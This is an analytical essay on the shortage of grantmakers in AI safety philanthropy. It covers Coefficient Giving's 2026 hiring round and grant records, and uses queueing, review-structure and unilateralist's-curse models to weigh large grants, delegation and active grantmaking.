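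Abramovitch is right that some ratios would be absurd, but 28 to 1 is a long way from 1 to 1. The ratio is also a poor measure of how busy grantmakers are. Coefficient Giving's technical team made more than 200 grants in 2025 and had three grant investigators late that year. If those three did most of the work, each made nearly 70 grants. That supports Abramovitch's point that a grantmaker can handle far more than three, but it leaves only about three working days per grant, and less after time spent on rejected proposals.

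The number of applicants would be a better measure of grantmakers' workload than the number of people in the field. A small funding round in 2026 by grantmaking.ai, a project under Manifund, drew 581 applications and made 33 grants, or nearly 18 applications for each grant. Applications are easier to count than everyone who might work on AI safety, and some come from people whom Abramovitch's figure of 1,400 leaves out. But they don't measure the work of finding founders, which Coefficient Giving most wants to expand.

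The last point in Abramovitch's reply is the hardest to answer. Someone choosing between joining a funder and starting an organization can't decide just from knowing that funders have money and too few projects. The better choice depends on how many good founders an extra grantmaker finds in a year, and neither side in the exchange had an estimate.

### The 2026 hiring round

When Muehlhauser published his appeal on 13 May 2026, Coefficient Giving had just extended its application deadline to 24 May because of "insufficient applications". On 25 June, a forum user posted a rejection email from the same round, in which the organization said it had received over 1,500 applications and could advance only a fraction of them. The user took this as proof that the shortage did not exist.

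The two statements could both be true. The 1,500 applied for roles across catastrophic risks, including biosecurity, and some presumably applied because of Muehlhauser's post and the extra time. He may also have meant that there were too few strong applicants. Even a harsh critic of the round, writing in a comment, assumed that most of the applications were AI-written and came from people who knew nothing about the field. The critic still expected at least ten qualified people per job, and suspected that the organization had extended the deadline to make its acceptance rate look more impressive.

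The total number of applicants is hard to interpret without knowing how many passed each stage. According to the email, the stronger candidates had exposure to AI safety, biosecurity or a related field, proposed projects that were plausibly important and neglected, and did well on a short written assignment. A bright person could easily lack that exposure. If Coefficient Giving filled 20 jobs, about as many as it advertised in its 2023 round, it would have hired roughly one applicant in 75.

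Later figures give only a rough idea of how the hiring went. The bulletin's estimate of Coefficient Giving's AI safety staff rose from 70 in the earlier 2026 edition to 75 in November. Some people hired after a May deadline wouldn't have started by then, and a change of five is well within the error of such an estimate, but there is no sign of a big jump. In September, Coefficient Giving said it was hiring aggressively and called staff time the main obstacle to having more impact. By 15 October, its careers page listed no open roles.

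Among the five funders that expected to give most in 2026, only the OpenAI Foundation was advertising grantmaking jobs on AI in the November bulletin. Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic (a Swiss funder of work on AI and other causes) and the Astralis Foundation had no open roles, though all three accepted expressions of interest. Funders may have just filled their jobs, or they may have had too few managers to take on new people. Someone who read in May that the field badly needed grantmakers would have found few jobs to apply for in October.

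### Why the jobs are hard to fill

Many people want to work for a funder. Over 1,500 applied to one hiring round, and Hazell says Coefficient Giving has little trouble attracting bright young candidates. The limit on funders' growth must therefore involve who gets through selection or who is willing to apply.

High standards keep the number of grantmakers down. 80,000 Hours says that funders struggle to hire because of the standards they set for anyone they'll trust to give away millions of dollars, and that even entry-level jobs are hard to get. Muehlhauser named four people his team had hired straight from university or soon after, and said that all of them directed large sums and contributed to strategy within 18 months. This suggests that long experience isn't essential, but it doesn't show whether the standards are too high, because it only covers people who were hired. Funders never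 see how the people they rejected would have done, so they could turn away good grantmakers for years without finding out.

Another reader pointed out that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford. That could mean the funder relies on famous universities as a shortcut, or only that it recruits from circles where such people are common. Either way, it could easily overlook good candidates from elsewhere.

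The shortage of managers explains why a funder might hire only a few junior candidates even when more are good enough. Muehlhauser said this was true of his own team. One commenter proposed hiring more managers, but funders find them the hardest people to hire. Hazell thought the scarcest candidates were those with roughly six or more years of experience who could supervise others and plan a whole area of work. Coefficient Giving also lost some of its most experienced AI strategists in 2025, including Ajeya Cotra.

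Funders also recruit experienced people from one another, as when Hazell moved to the Astralis Foundation. Michael Belinsky, who led the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, a science foundation, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026, and by November Schmidt's website still listed no successor. These moves may put people where they can do more good, but they don't increase the number of grantmakers in the field.

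Whether a grantmaker can be trusted with money may matter less than it used to. Hazell explained that a busy manager can't easily check a grantmaker's judgement. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. This saves managers' time, so each manager may be able to take on more grantmakers. But fewer colleagues can now stop a poor grantmaker's mistake, which is a reason to be even more careful about hiring.

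Pay matters most for technical and senior people. Favaloro had already found technical grantmakers hard to hire. According to the CEO's letter, some candidates think they would do about as much good as grantmakers as they would doing safety work at an AI company, where they could earn millions of dollars a year. Coefficient Giving won't match that, though it was considering changes to make its pay more competitive. This convincingly explains why a strong candidate might turn down an offer, but not why a funder would reject so many junior applicants.

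Anthropic's listing will probably make the competition for staff worse at first. Its 5,300 employees hold an average of about $44 million each, and many must wait months before they can sell most of their shares. Once they can sell, some may be able to afford a lower-paid job, and a few might become good grantmakers. Others will prefer to start organizations or give their own money away.

Even without the pay gap, some experienced people wouldn't want the work. Hazell speculated that they were less willing to try something so unusual. He also listed drawbacks of the job, including that grantmakers seldom get to study one question deeply and that few people outside see what they have achieved. 80,000 Hours adds that the experience may not help much in a career outside AI safety. A bigger salary would only partly compensate a researcher who likes research for these drawbacks.

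### Training, shortcuts and faster grants

Few people arrive with the right experience, so several organizations have tried to provide it. The Astra Fellowship, run by the research centre Constellation, has included strategy and governance projects linked to grantmaking. Ambitious Impact, which helps people start charities, teaches grantmaking and donor advice in its Impactful Philanthropy programme. In May 2026, a forum user named Sophie Kim was recruiting grantmakers to help write a course on AI safety grantmaking for BlueDot Impact, a training organization.

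80,000 Hours hadn't found many training opportunities specific to grantmaking. The descriptions of these programmes don't include the number of participants who became grantmakers, or a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. It's too early to expect either from Kim's course, but the older programmes could follow up with former participants fairly cheaply.

Peter Slattery, another forum user, suggested letting people start with very small grants or part-time work, then giving larger budgets to those whose results funders judged best. He also thought Coefficient Giving could direct applicants who narrowly missed a job to places where they could gain experience. I prefer this idea to another course because it could also test the hiring bar. If people just below the bar made grants about as well as people just above it, the funder would have a reason to lower it.

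People who aren't training to be grantmakers can also make grants part-time. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) claims that grantmaking is much easier to scale up by using part-timers than by filling a foundation with full-time professionals, since many people know of a few good opportunities that a professional would miss.

By 1 November 2026, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, nearly all of them that year. Its rapid grants average about $3,000. Applying takes about 15 minutes, and decisions take five days on average. The bulletin counts the equivalent of one full-time grantmaker at BlueDot, though two of its employees have the title "Talent Investor". Coefficient Giving directs more money per person but makes far fewer decisions, so counting dollars alone would understate how productive BlueDot's staff are. These figures don't measure how well the recipients used the money.

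Coefficient Giving automatically filters submissions to Project Tailwind, its call for people who want to start AI safety organizations, removing those that have nothing to do with catastrophic risks from AI or that appear to be AI-generated. This saves staff from reading proposals that are easy to reject, but AI also makes it easier to send in plausible-looking proposals, and reviewing these takes up some of the time saved. Staff still have the harder task of judging whether a founder will do what the proposal promises.

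The largest measured change in 2026 came from changing how grantmakers work. In March, Coefficient Giving's CEO warned in a letter that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because some teams would spend their scarce time helping to create new organizations. By September, its AI commitments were on track to nearly triple. Coefficient Giving had planned to hire about 70 people across the whole organization in 2026 and had 217 staff by November. Even if all 70 had joined and nobody had left, its staff would have grown by only about half.

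Bigger grants and quicker decisions must account for much of the rest. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made for catastrophic risks date from 2026. It has also shortened its investigations and removed steps from the approval process. For example, 12 days after first talking to Jacob Tsimerman, it approved an initial $10 million for an institute he founded, which will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

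So a funder can give away much more money without a matching increase in staff. Muehlhauser's claim that hiring one fewer person leaves millions unspent for a year therefore looks weaker, at least for large grants to people the funder already trusts. Making small grants to unfamiliar applicants and starting organizations from scratch take more staff time per dollar, so the shortage may now affect those most. The faster process could also lead to worse grants. Coefficient Giving can't yet tell whether it has, because Resolution and the mathematics institute have barely begun to spend their money.

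## What theory predicts when review time is scarcer than money

A funder whose staff time is scarcer than its money has a reason to make large grants, even if small ones do more good per dollar. Suppose it has a fixed number of dollars and staff hours to spend in a year. Each possible grant costs *d* dollars, takes *h* hours and does *v* units of good, however the funder measures that. The funder wants the set of grants with the highest total value that fits within both limits.

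A grantmaker should rank grants by *v*/*d*, the value per dollar, if money runs out first, and by *v*/*h*, the value per hour, if hours run out first. When both are short, a grant is worth making if *v* is greater than *ad* + *bh*, where *a* is the value a dollar could produce in its next best use and *b* is the same for an hour. With enough spare money, *a* falls towards zero and the grant's dollar cost stops affecting the decision.

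### Large grants, small grants and delegation

In an invented example, a $10 million grant needs 200 hours of staff time and yields 100 units of value, while a $100,000 grant needs 40 hours and yields 4 units. The funder could also spend 100 hours checking an intermediary (an organization that takes the funder's money and chooses the final recipients), which would then make fifty of the small grants. The intermediary chooses less well, so each of its grants yields 70% as much value as a small grant chosen by the funder.

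| | Cost | Funder's hours | Units of value | Units per $1 million | Units per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large grant | $10 million | 200 | 100 | 10 | 0.5 |
| One small grant | $100,000 | 40 | 4 | 40 | 0.1 |
| Fifty small grants through an intermediary | $5 million | 100 | 140 | 28 | 1.4 |

The small grant does four times as much good per dollar, but 1,000 hours are enough for either five large grants worth 500 units in total or twenty-five small ones worth 100. A funder with $50 million and 1,000 hours that chose grants only by value per dollar would give up four-fifths of the good it could have done and leave $47.5 million unspent. With less money, it should mix the two. For $21.5 million and 1,000 hours, the best combination of the funder's own grants is two large and fifteen small, which uses up both budgets and yields 260 units.

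Delegation does more good per hour of the funder's time than making either large or small grants directly. Even if the intermediary's choices were only 25% as good as the funder's own, delegating would do as much good with the 100 hours as making large grants. But if the intermediary also needs 40 hours per grant, its staff spend 2,000 hours, and the yield per hour of everyone's time is about 0.07 units, which is worse than if the funder had made the small grants itself. Delegation helps most when the intermediary can use people who would never have worked for the funder. If both recruit from the same few experienced grantmakers, delegation mostly moves the shortage to the intermediary.

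### When the ranking changes

The example depends mainly on review hours rising more slowly than grant size. The large grant costs a hundred times as much as the small one but takes only five times as long to review. If it took a hundred times as long, it would need 4,000 hours, and the small grant would be four times better per hour as well as per dollar. The two grants are equally good per hour when the large one takes 1,000 hours.

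The assumption seems about right for legal and administrative work. In the comments on Muehlhauser's appeal for grantmakers, forum user Jay K wrote that a funder's legal risk and operating costs rise roughly in line with the number of grants, whatever their size. Grants to individuals, grants abroad and restricted grants cost extra, and many of these are small. Another commenter, Jo, pointed out that short grants to independent researchers take far more grantmaking time per person funded than grants to organizations.

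The assumption is least safe for a large grant to people the funder doesn't know. The investigator may have to help design the organization, find it a second leader and talk to dozens of referees, and could easily spend more than 1,000 hours. The assumption can also fail for small grants. If the funder found a way to review each one in 8 hours without choosing any worse, small grants would match the large ones at 0.5 units an hour. BlueDot's rapid grants are an attempt at something like this.

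There also have to be enough good large grants. The fifth may be worth much less than the first, and the funder should turn to small grants once the next large one would yield under 20 units, the amount 200 hours of small grants would produce. The hours per grant must also include time spent on rejections. The grantmaking.ai round had nearly 18 applications per grant, so spending two hours on each rejected application would have added about 33 hours to each small grant.

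A funder can save money for later years but can't save staff hours. The money that Muehlhauser worried would sit in an account for another year would still be available afterward. In the example, large grants remain the better use of an hour only if a saved $1 million would later yield less than about 8.4 units. Since the large grant yields 10 units per $1 million now, a funder that expected to spend its savings nearly as well next year should give its scarce hours to small grants and save the remaining money. People who expect AI to change the world within a few years will put a low value on waiting, which strengthens their case for large grants.

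Finally, the 4 units may leave out part of a small grant's value, since it can also show whether an unknown researcher can run something bigger. A funder that looks only at the value produced this year will underrate such grants, and after a few years it may have no new candidates for $10 million grants.

### Why waiting times grow so quickly

The same shortage of hours can produce long delays even if the funder eventually reads everything. Suppose a grantmaker can review ten proposals a month, and proposals arrive at random. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with one reviewer and review times that vary a lot, the average time from arrival to decision is

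1 / (capacity − arrivals).

When 8 proposals arrive a month, the average delay is half a month, the grantmaker is busy 80% of the time, and an average of 4 proposals are under review or waiting. At 9.5 a month, the delay is two months, the grantmaker is busy 95% of the time, and the average rises to 19 proposals. At 9.9, the delay is ten months, the grantmaker is busy 99% of the time, and the average is 99 proposals. The delay grows because a reviewer with almost no free time can't catch up after a busy spell. With ten or more arrivals a month, the queue never settles at a stable average length, and the funder has to hire, read faster, close its call or reject proposals unread.

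A long wait is therefore weak evidence that a funder needs many more people. If 9.9 proposals arrive each month, capacity for one more review a month would cut the average wait from ten months to less than one. The number of grants would hardly change, because the funder was already reviewing all the proposals, though some applicants would have given up while waiting.

The formula applies to a queue that has run under the same conditions for a very long time. A fund that started with an empty inbox and had 9.9 arrivals a month would need decades to build up an average wait of ten months. When an AI safety funder takes that long, the more likely cause is a period when more proposals arrived than it could handle, or a sudden backlog, which an open call can create. If 60 extra proposals arrive at once, a grantmaker who can review two more proposals a month than usually arrive needs about 30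 months to clear them. With a margin of half a proposal a month, it takes ten years. This makes Cotra's decision to hold off on open calls when she was working alone look sensible.

The order of review also affects who waits. Suppose 5 of the 9.5 monthly arrivals are renewals, and the grantmaker always starts on a waiting renewal before a new application. The overall average time stays at two months, but a renewal now takes about nine days on average and a new application nearly four months. Existing grantees would find the funder much quicker than new applicants would, even though nobody had decided that new applicants mattered less.

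### One reviewer or two

A funder short of review time also has to decide how many people should judge each proposal. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares ways of combining two fallible reviewers' judgments. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both reviewers approve it. In a polyarchy, a project that one reviewer rejects goes to the other, and either can approve it. A funder with several layers of approval is like a hierarchy, while a field with several independent funders is more like a polyarchy.

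Suppose each reviewer passes 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent. If both must approve, 64% of good projects get through (0.8 × 0.8) and 9% of bad ones (0.3 × 0.3). If one approval is enough, a project fails only when both reject it, so 96% of good projects get through and 51% of bad ones. Requiring two approvals blocks most bad projects but also rejects more than a third of the good ones.

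Sah and Stiglitz point out that the two arrangements differ only over projects on which the reviewers disagree. In this example, the reviewers disagree about 32% of good projects and 42% of bad ones. If half of all proposals are good, and a good project's benefit equals a bad one's harm, funding the disputed projects does more harm than good on average, so the funder should require both approvals. If the benefit is more than about 1.3 times the harm, one approval should be enough. When only a fifth of proposals are good, the benefit has to be more than 5.25 times the harm.

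Reviewers may also adjust their standards to the system. In a polyarchy, each knows that other reviewers have already rejected some of the projects they see and that nobody will catch a mistaken approval, so they set a higher standard than they would in a hierarchy. With fixed standards, a worse pool of projects favours the hierarchy, but this adjustment can reverse that result. When Sah and Stiglitz let reviewers choose their standards, in a special case with equal gains and losses, the polyarchy did better whenever fewer than half the projects were good. In an earlier version, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), they judged the conditions that favour polyarchies more plausible. However, they were thinking of profit-seeking firms, and a bad investment usually harms the investor more than it harms the world.

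Both arrangements use hours that could have gone to unread proposals. Suppose a funder has 100 proposals, half of them good, and that funding a good project gains one unit while funding a bad one loses one. A single reviewer who reads each proposal once produces a net gain of 25 units. If a second reviewer checks the 55 that pass, the gain rises to 27.5, but the total number of reviews rises to 155. The funder would have gained nearly 39 units if it had used the extra 55 reviews on new proposals of the same quality. So while unread proposals remain, a second review can add less than a first review of a new proposal, which supports Coefficient Giving's decision to require active approval from only one person besides the investigator.

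The answer changes if bad projects do harm. When each bad project loses three units, the single reviewer produces a net loss of 5 units, while the pair produces a net gain of 18.5.

In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz added a cost for each review and let the number of reviewers vary. As reviews become more expensive, the best hierarchy has fewer levels and the best polyarchy has fewer members. They also compared both with a committee, in which everyone reads every project at the same time. A committee avoids the delay of passing projects from one person to the next, but it uses the most reviewer time. A funder short of reviewer time should therefore be wary of committees unless a few weeks' delay would seriously harm the projects.

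All this assumes that reviewers form their own opinions. If two grantmakers consult the same referee, the second opinion adds little. One startup in Alfrink's 2019 post could apply to at least four funders but effectively had one reviewer, because the other funders deferred to that one.

### Harmful projects and independent funders

If any one funder can approve a project, a harmful project is more likely to be funded as the number of funders grows. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, modelled a group of people who all want to do good and can each act alone. Each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. If everyone acts on their own estimate, the action happens whenever the most optimistic person thinks it worthwhile.

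If *N* unselfish people each make an unbiased estimate of the value of an action whose true value *V* is below zero, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*, where *F*(−*V*) is the chance that one person's error is too small to make the action look good. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one funder would back the project 16% of the time. The chance that at least one funder backs it rises to about 50% with four funders and 82% with ten.

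Bostrom and colleagues note that the same problem arises in reverse when any member of a group can block an action. If a project has a true value of +1 and needs four people's approval, there is again about a 50% chance that at least one of them will wrongly block it. A large funder with a long approval chain may be guarding against the original curse but wrongly rejecting good projects.

The model only partly fits funding, because a research organization that needs $10 million a year may have to convince several funders, so one enthusiast with a small budget can't start it alone. The curse applies better to cheap projects with effects that are hard to undo, such as publishing a dangerous technique or running a clumsy campaign that turns politicians against the whole field. Having only one funder, even a careful one, doesn't prevent harmful grants either. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post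 thought that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, which it decided on alone, looked fairly terrible in hindsight.

Funders who know about the unilateralist's curse can partly correct for it by setting a higher bar for acting alone. In one version of the model, where projects are as likely to be harmful as beneficial, the best rule is to act only if a project's estimated value is above 0.54 when there are two people, or above 1 when there are four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that a rational funder would realise its decision matters only if everyone else has declined, and would treat those refusals as evidence against the project. With fifteen people whose impressions are right 75% of the time, this reasoning leads each person with a favourable impression to act only about 15% of the time. The chance that a harmful project goes ahead is then about 42%, compared with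 99% if they all trust their first impressions.

That is still a lot of harm, and the post recommends collaboration instead. A majority vote among the same fifteen people would be wrong less than 2% of the time, but it would take hours from all fifteen. It would take less time for funders to warn one another about the few projects they think are harmful and otherwise decide separately. They would have to trust each other with blunt comments about people they all know.

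In the discussion of *Issues with centralised grantmaking*, a forum user called the unilateralist's curse only one consideration against dispersed funding, to be weighed against the good projects that central funders miss. The historical case for caution is not strong either. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues conceded that history doesn't bear out their principle. *Select examples of adverse selection* lists advantages of independent funders that the model leaves out: access to different networks, competition to decide quickly, and applicants who are less afraid to criticize a funder when it isn't the only one. The projects that a single funder would miss seem the bigger worry for ordinary research grants, where failure mostly means wasted money, but a second approval is worth the review time for the minority of projects that could do serious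 damage.

### Does unspent money mean too few grantmakers?

In the hours-and-dollars model, unspent money doesn't necessarily mean that a funder needs more grantmakers. It means that dollars aren't the limit, but another hour of staff time is valuable only if it would lead to a grant worth making. If the current staff have already investigated everything promising, hiring more grantmakers would only add time to review the rest.

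In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, Aaron Scher described four combinations of money and strong applicants and guessed what grantmakers should do in each.

| | Many strong applicants | Few strong applicants |
|---|---|---|
| **Little money** | Choose carefully among them, which may not take many grantmakers | Do direct work, and perhaps raise funds |
| **Plenty of money** | Lower the bar, though more staff may be useful to meet demand and avoid harmful grants | Unclear, but perhaps stop hiring and move grantmakers to direct work |

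Because some money is unspent, the top row is ruled out and only the two bottom cells remain. Scher placed Coefficient Giving in the bottom right. Jay K agreed that hiring was hard to justify in that cell, but thought the field might be in the bottom left, depending partly on how much one values projects by people who doubt that advanced AI will come soon. He also doubted that a funder with many strong applicants could just lower its bar and pay them, because donors limit overheads and causes, a grant can damage the funder's reputation, and every grant needs legal work.

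The main weakness of Scher's table is that a funder must already know how strong its applicants are to use it, and staff spend their hours finding that out. A funder whose applicants are mostly plausible but unfamiliar will see few obviously strong ones and place itself in the bottom right, even though a proper investigation might have put it in the bottom left. Hazell's account of plausible proposals that nobody had time to evaluate fits this description. Favaloro's search found surprisingly few excellent technical projects, which is evidence on the other side.

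A funder could test whether it needs more readers by fully investigating a random sample of the proposals it turned away for lack of time. At 40 hours each, 25 proposals would take 1,000 hours, more than half of one person's working year. That is a lot of time for a busy team, but much less than ten new hires would spend reading proposals that turn out to be poor. If several of the 25 cleared the funding bar, the case for more readers would be strong.

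### Investigating less

Buhl was the forum user who asked Muehlhauser why funders should hire instead of investigating less. As an outsider, Buhl had the impression that Coefficient Giving's grantmakers spent a fair amount of time forming their own detailed views about each grant. Hazell replied that funders were already becoming less rigorous. This confirmed that they could save hours by investigating less, but left open whether they should go further.

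How long a funder should spend on each investigation depends partly on how much harm bad grants do. Suppose a 40-hour investigation approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, while a 20-hour version approves 75% and 35%. Half the proposals are good, and there are more than staff have time to review. If each good project gains one unit of value and each bad one loses one, 1,000 hours of 40-hour investigations yield 6.25 units and 1,000 hours of 20-hour investigations yield 10. If each bad project loses two units instead, the longer investigations yield more, at 2.5 units to 1.25. To decide how thoroughly to investigate, a funder needs some idea of these losses and of how much worse its decisions become when it spends less time on them.

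Scott Alexander raised a similar challenge. The temporary evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), sometimes including him, spend a month or two looking at applicants and then move millions of dollars based on fairly common-sense judgements. He argued that either this works and Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, or it doesn't and SFF may be doing harm and should stop.

Muehlhauser replied that many of SFF's grantees were groups Coefficient Giving already supported and was happy to fund generously. In some other cases he knew something specific that made him pessimistic, and he wondered whether evaluators with more time and context would have decided differently. Quick reviews may work well for organizations with a public record and badly for those whose problems only insiders know about. That could help resolve Alexander's dilemma. It would also suggest that a funder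 with spare money should review the first kind quickly and save long investigations for the second, though the funder would need a way to tell them apart at the start.

Less rigour could also cost a funder money. Hazell argues that more grantmakers would unlock more capital. If donors give more when they trust the people who review their grants, less careful review might save time but reduce donations. This matters little to a funder that already has more than it can spend, but could matter a great deal to advisers trying to win over new donors.

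### What active grantmaking has to achieve

Buhl guessed that the best reason to hire was active grantmaking, and Muehlhauser's case also depends on it. If more staff time does produce more founders, a funder with plenty of money but few strong applicants still has valuable work for new grantmakers.

The invented example shows roughly how often active grantmaking would have to succeed to be worth the time. Suppose that designing a project, finding a founder and helping start the organization takes 500 hours, and that a successful project is worth 100 units. Even if every attempt succeeded, this would yield 0.2 units an hour, so staff should first read any large proposals that are waiting, which yield 0.5. If only small proposals are left, active grantmaking is better as long as more than half the attempts succeed. If nothing worth funding is left, even a low success rate is better than leaving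 the money unspent.

On this reasoning, Coefficient Giving's decision to close its governance call makes sense only if its staff expected an hour of searching for founders to do more good than an hour of reviewing the applications they gave up. That could be true if the gaps they had identified were much more important than anything applicants proposed. The public evidence consists mostly of examples. Jay K named several cases where he thought the approach had worked, including many of the research organizations Convergent Research helped start, but he also suspected that experience in business was evidence against it. Successful cases alone give little indication of how many hours went into attempts that failed.

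The founder's other options also matter. If the founder would otherwise have done work worth 50 units, the new project adds only 50, and every attempt in the example would have to succeed just to match the small grants. Buhl's experience with incubators suggested that this problem is common, because it is hard to find someone talented enough who isn't already doing something as good. It is also hard to pass on a vision for a project to someone else. Buhl's rule of thumb was that founding one project oneself usually does more good than getting others to found a couple.

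Suppose a grantmaker has 1,200 hours a year for active grantmaking, each attempt to start a project takes 500 hours, and half of the attempts succeed. That makes 1.2 new projects a year. If the founders would otherwise have done work half as valuable, the grantmaker has added the equivalent of 0.6 of a project and would have added more in the first year by founding a project. But a founder is tied to that project, while the grantmaker can start more. By the end of the second year the grantmaker is ahead, provided the early projects survive without further help. The comparison also matters less for people who are good at judging and advising others but would make poor founders.

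Scher wondered whether funders should skip active grantmaking and put more money into ordinary fieldbuilding. The model partly supports this suggestion. A $10 million grant to a good training programme might take 200 hours of grantmakers' time, and the programme's own staff would then do the slow work of finding and preparing people. But such a programme can't easily produce a founder for one particular gap, and Muehlhauser wants more grantmakers in order to fill gaps of that kind.

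## What the grant record shows about size, renewals and open calls

If staff shortages push a funder towards large grants, Coefficient Giving's grants should have become larger as its money grew faster than its staff. Its published grant lists allow a rough check.

### From 107 grants to a few very large ones

The early years show no such trend. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* took the 107 grants then listed under AI risk, adjusted them for inflation and fitted a straight line to their size over time. A grant's date explained only 0.4% of the variation in size. Annual totals rose by about $9 million a year between 2015 and 2021, but with only seven totals, this could be chance. A later test suggested that grant sizes might follow a lognormal distribution. If they do, a few very large grants pull the mean well above the median, and the mean is a poor guide to what a typical grantee received.

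*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found that Open Philanthropy's funding for technical research had fallen since a peak in 2022. It counted $28 million in technical grants for 2024, up to about October, and 68% of that went to tests of what AI systems can do. Excluding those tests, technical funding had fallen by about 80% in two years. For much of the first of those years, Cotra was the only person at Open Philanthropy focused mainly on technical grants.

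The figures for 2025 and 2026 look different. *AI safety funder bulletin* gives the number and total value of grants listed for Coefficient Giving's two main funds in this area. Dividing the total value by the number of grants gives the mean grant size.

| Fund and period | Grants | Total | Mean grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating Transformative AI Fund, 2025 | 189 | $324.3 million | $1.7 million |
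| Navigating Transformative AI Fund, 2026 to mid-October | 75 | $240.6 million | $3.2 million |
| Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund, 2025 | 43 | $85.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund, 2026 to mid-October | 13 | $46.3 million | $3.6 million |

The mean grant rose by at least 80% in each fund, even though the 2026 lists leave out the grants to Resolution, Redwood Research and Tsimerman's institute. Adding those three brings the 2026 total to about $527 million across 91 grants, a mean of $5.8 million. Those three grants and Epoch AI's $68 million make up more than half of the known money, whether or not the lists already include the Epoch grant. The four grants are about 30% of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to commit over the whole year.

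The lists have other gaps. Coefficient Giving's technical team alone made more than 200 grants in 2025, but the list for the whole Navigating Transformative AI Fund has only 189. Grants also appear late or change category, and the second fund's 2025 total fell by $12 million in two weeks. If the missing grants are mostly small, the means in the table are too high. But even adding a hundred grants of $100,000 each would only lower the 2026 mean to about $2.8 million, still well above the 2025 mean.

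Besides making grants, Coefficient Giving invests in AI and biosecurity companies. To avoid having a financial stake in firms its policy work might affect, it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. It expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

The lists contain nothing about rejected proposals or the hours each grant took, so they can't reveal directly whether staff time was short.

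The totals don't separate renewals from first grants or include medians, but individual entries help a little. Open Philanthropy noted that £1.9 million for the fellowship organization ERA followed earlier support, and that $26,675 for a paper at Rutgers University came through an open call. Someone could count such notes year by year, but would have to read them carefully, because a simple count would group grants that end support with grants that expand it. For example, Open Philanthropy gave $582,000 to FABRIC, an education charity it had funded before, as an "exit grant" to cover about a year of costs.

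### Why the biggest grants are so big

Resolution was about a month old when it announced its $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving in July 2026, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation, while Coefficient Giving says complex grants usually take four to six months.

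The conditions let Coefficient Giving commit quickly and leave part of the judgement for later, when someone will have to check the hiring and computing needs. The base also includes a small budget for Resolution to fund outside researchers and shared infrastructure. Resolution's staff will choose those grants, so Coefficient Giving doesn't have to investigate each one.

The size of the Redwood grant is less clear. Stan reported that Redwood was running on $36 million from Coefficient Giving, but Coefficient Giving described a recent recommendation of more than $70 million over two years. The smaller figure could be one year of the larger grant or an earlier grant.

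Coefficient Giving's stated reasons for bigger grants are mostly about timing. It thinks AI that transforms the world may arrive within a few years, and it expects more philanthropic money to enter the field. Organizations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive now is worth more than money they receive in two years. Coefficient Giving has also encouraged its strongest grantees to ask for more, including for computing power and for salaries that can compete for sought-after researchers. So some grants are bigger because the research costs more. Resolution, for instance, pays much more than nonprofits and universities do.

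The funder mentions staff time less directly. It lists several changes, including bigger grants and shorter investigations, and writes that they let each grantmaker do much more. This suggests that large grants save staff time, but it doesn't show that the funder chooses them over better small grants for that reason. Longer grants may also save time. Epoch's renewal covers three years, which saves the funder two investigations if it would otherwise have done one every year.

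The governance team moved towards finding founders, although Muehlhauser thought this took the most staff time per dollar. This is evidence that the team wasn't only trying to give out as much money as possible per hour of work. I think the large grants come mainly from a belief that a few organizations should grow very fast, and saving staff time makes that belief easier to act on.

### Three open calls

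A funder's decisions to open and close calls are better evidence of its capacity than its statements are, because a call commits staff to reading whatever arrives. Cotra held off on open calls when she worked alone. By February 2025, the technical team had grown and announced its $40 million call. Applicants started with a 300-word expression of interest, which let staff turn down unsuitable ideas before anyone wrote a full proposal.

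Technical grants rose by $117 million between 2024 and 2025. That is nearly three times the planned size of the call, so either the call paid out much more than planned or other technical grants grew too. The published totals don't separate the two, and they don't include the number of applications. The team made more than 200 grants, with a mean size under $800,000, less than half the mean for the Navigating Transformative AI Fund's list. At this stage, extra staff and a faster process coincided with many medium-sized grants.

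This is the best evidence in the grant record that staff had been limiting technical funding, since the money had been there the year before. A December 2024 forum post, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, suggested that Open Philanthropy was probably underfunding technical nonprofits such as FAR.AI, partly because it had struggled to hire. By January 2026, FAR.AI reported more than $30 million in commitments from the previous year in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Coefficient Giving was one of its main supporters, though several other funders contributed.

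However, the approval process changed along with the team, so the increase doesn't show how much each new grantmaker added or that good projects had been waiting. The call may have prompted proposals that nobody would otherwise have written, or the team may have accepted weaker proposals. Only comparing what the 2024 and 2025 grantees achieved could distinguish these explanations.

Muehlhauser's team had closed its AI governance call by May 2026 to make time for finding founders, and he wrote that he would rather have had enough staff to do both. This is strong evidence that staff time was scarce, since the team gave up proposals it might have wanted.

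Project Tailwind, which opened on 9 September 2026, tries to get some of both. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) invites people to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". The funder lists initiatives it would like to see, and would-be founders express an interest. Funding comes in three stages:

- $200,000 to $2 million before an organization is properly under way;
- $2 million to $20 million to establish it;
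- $20 million to $200 million or more to expand it.

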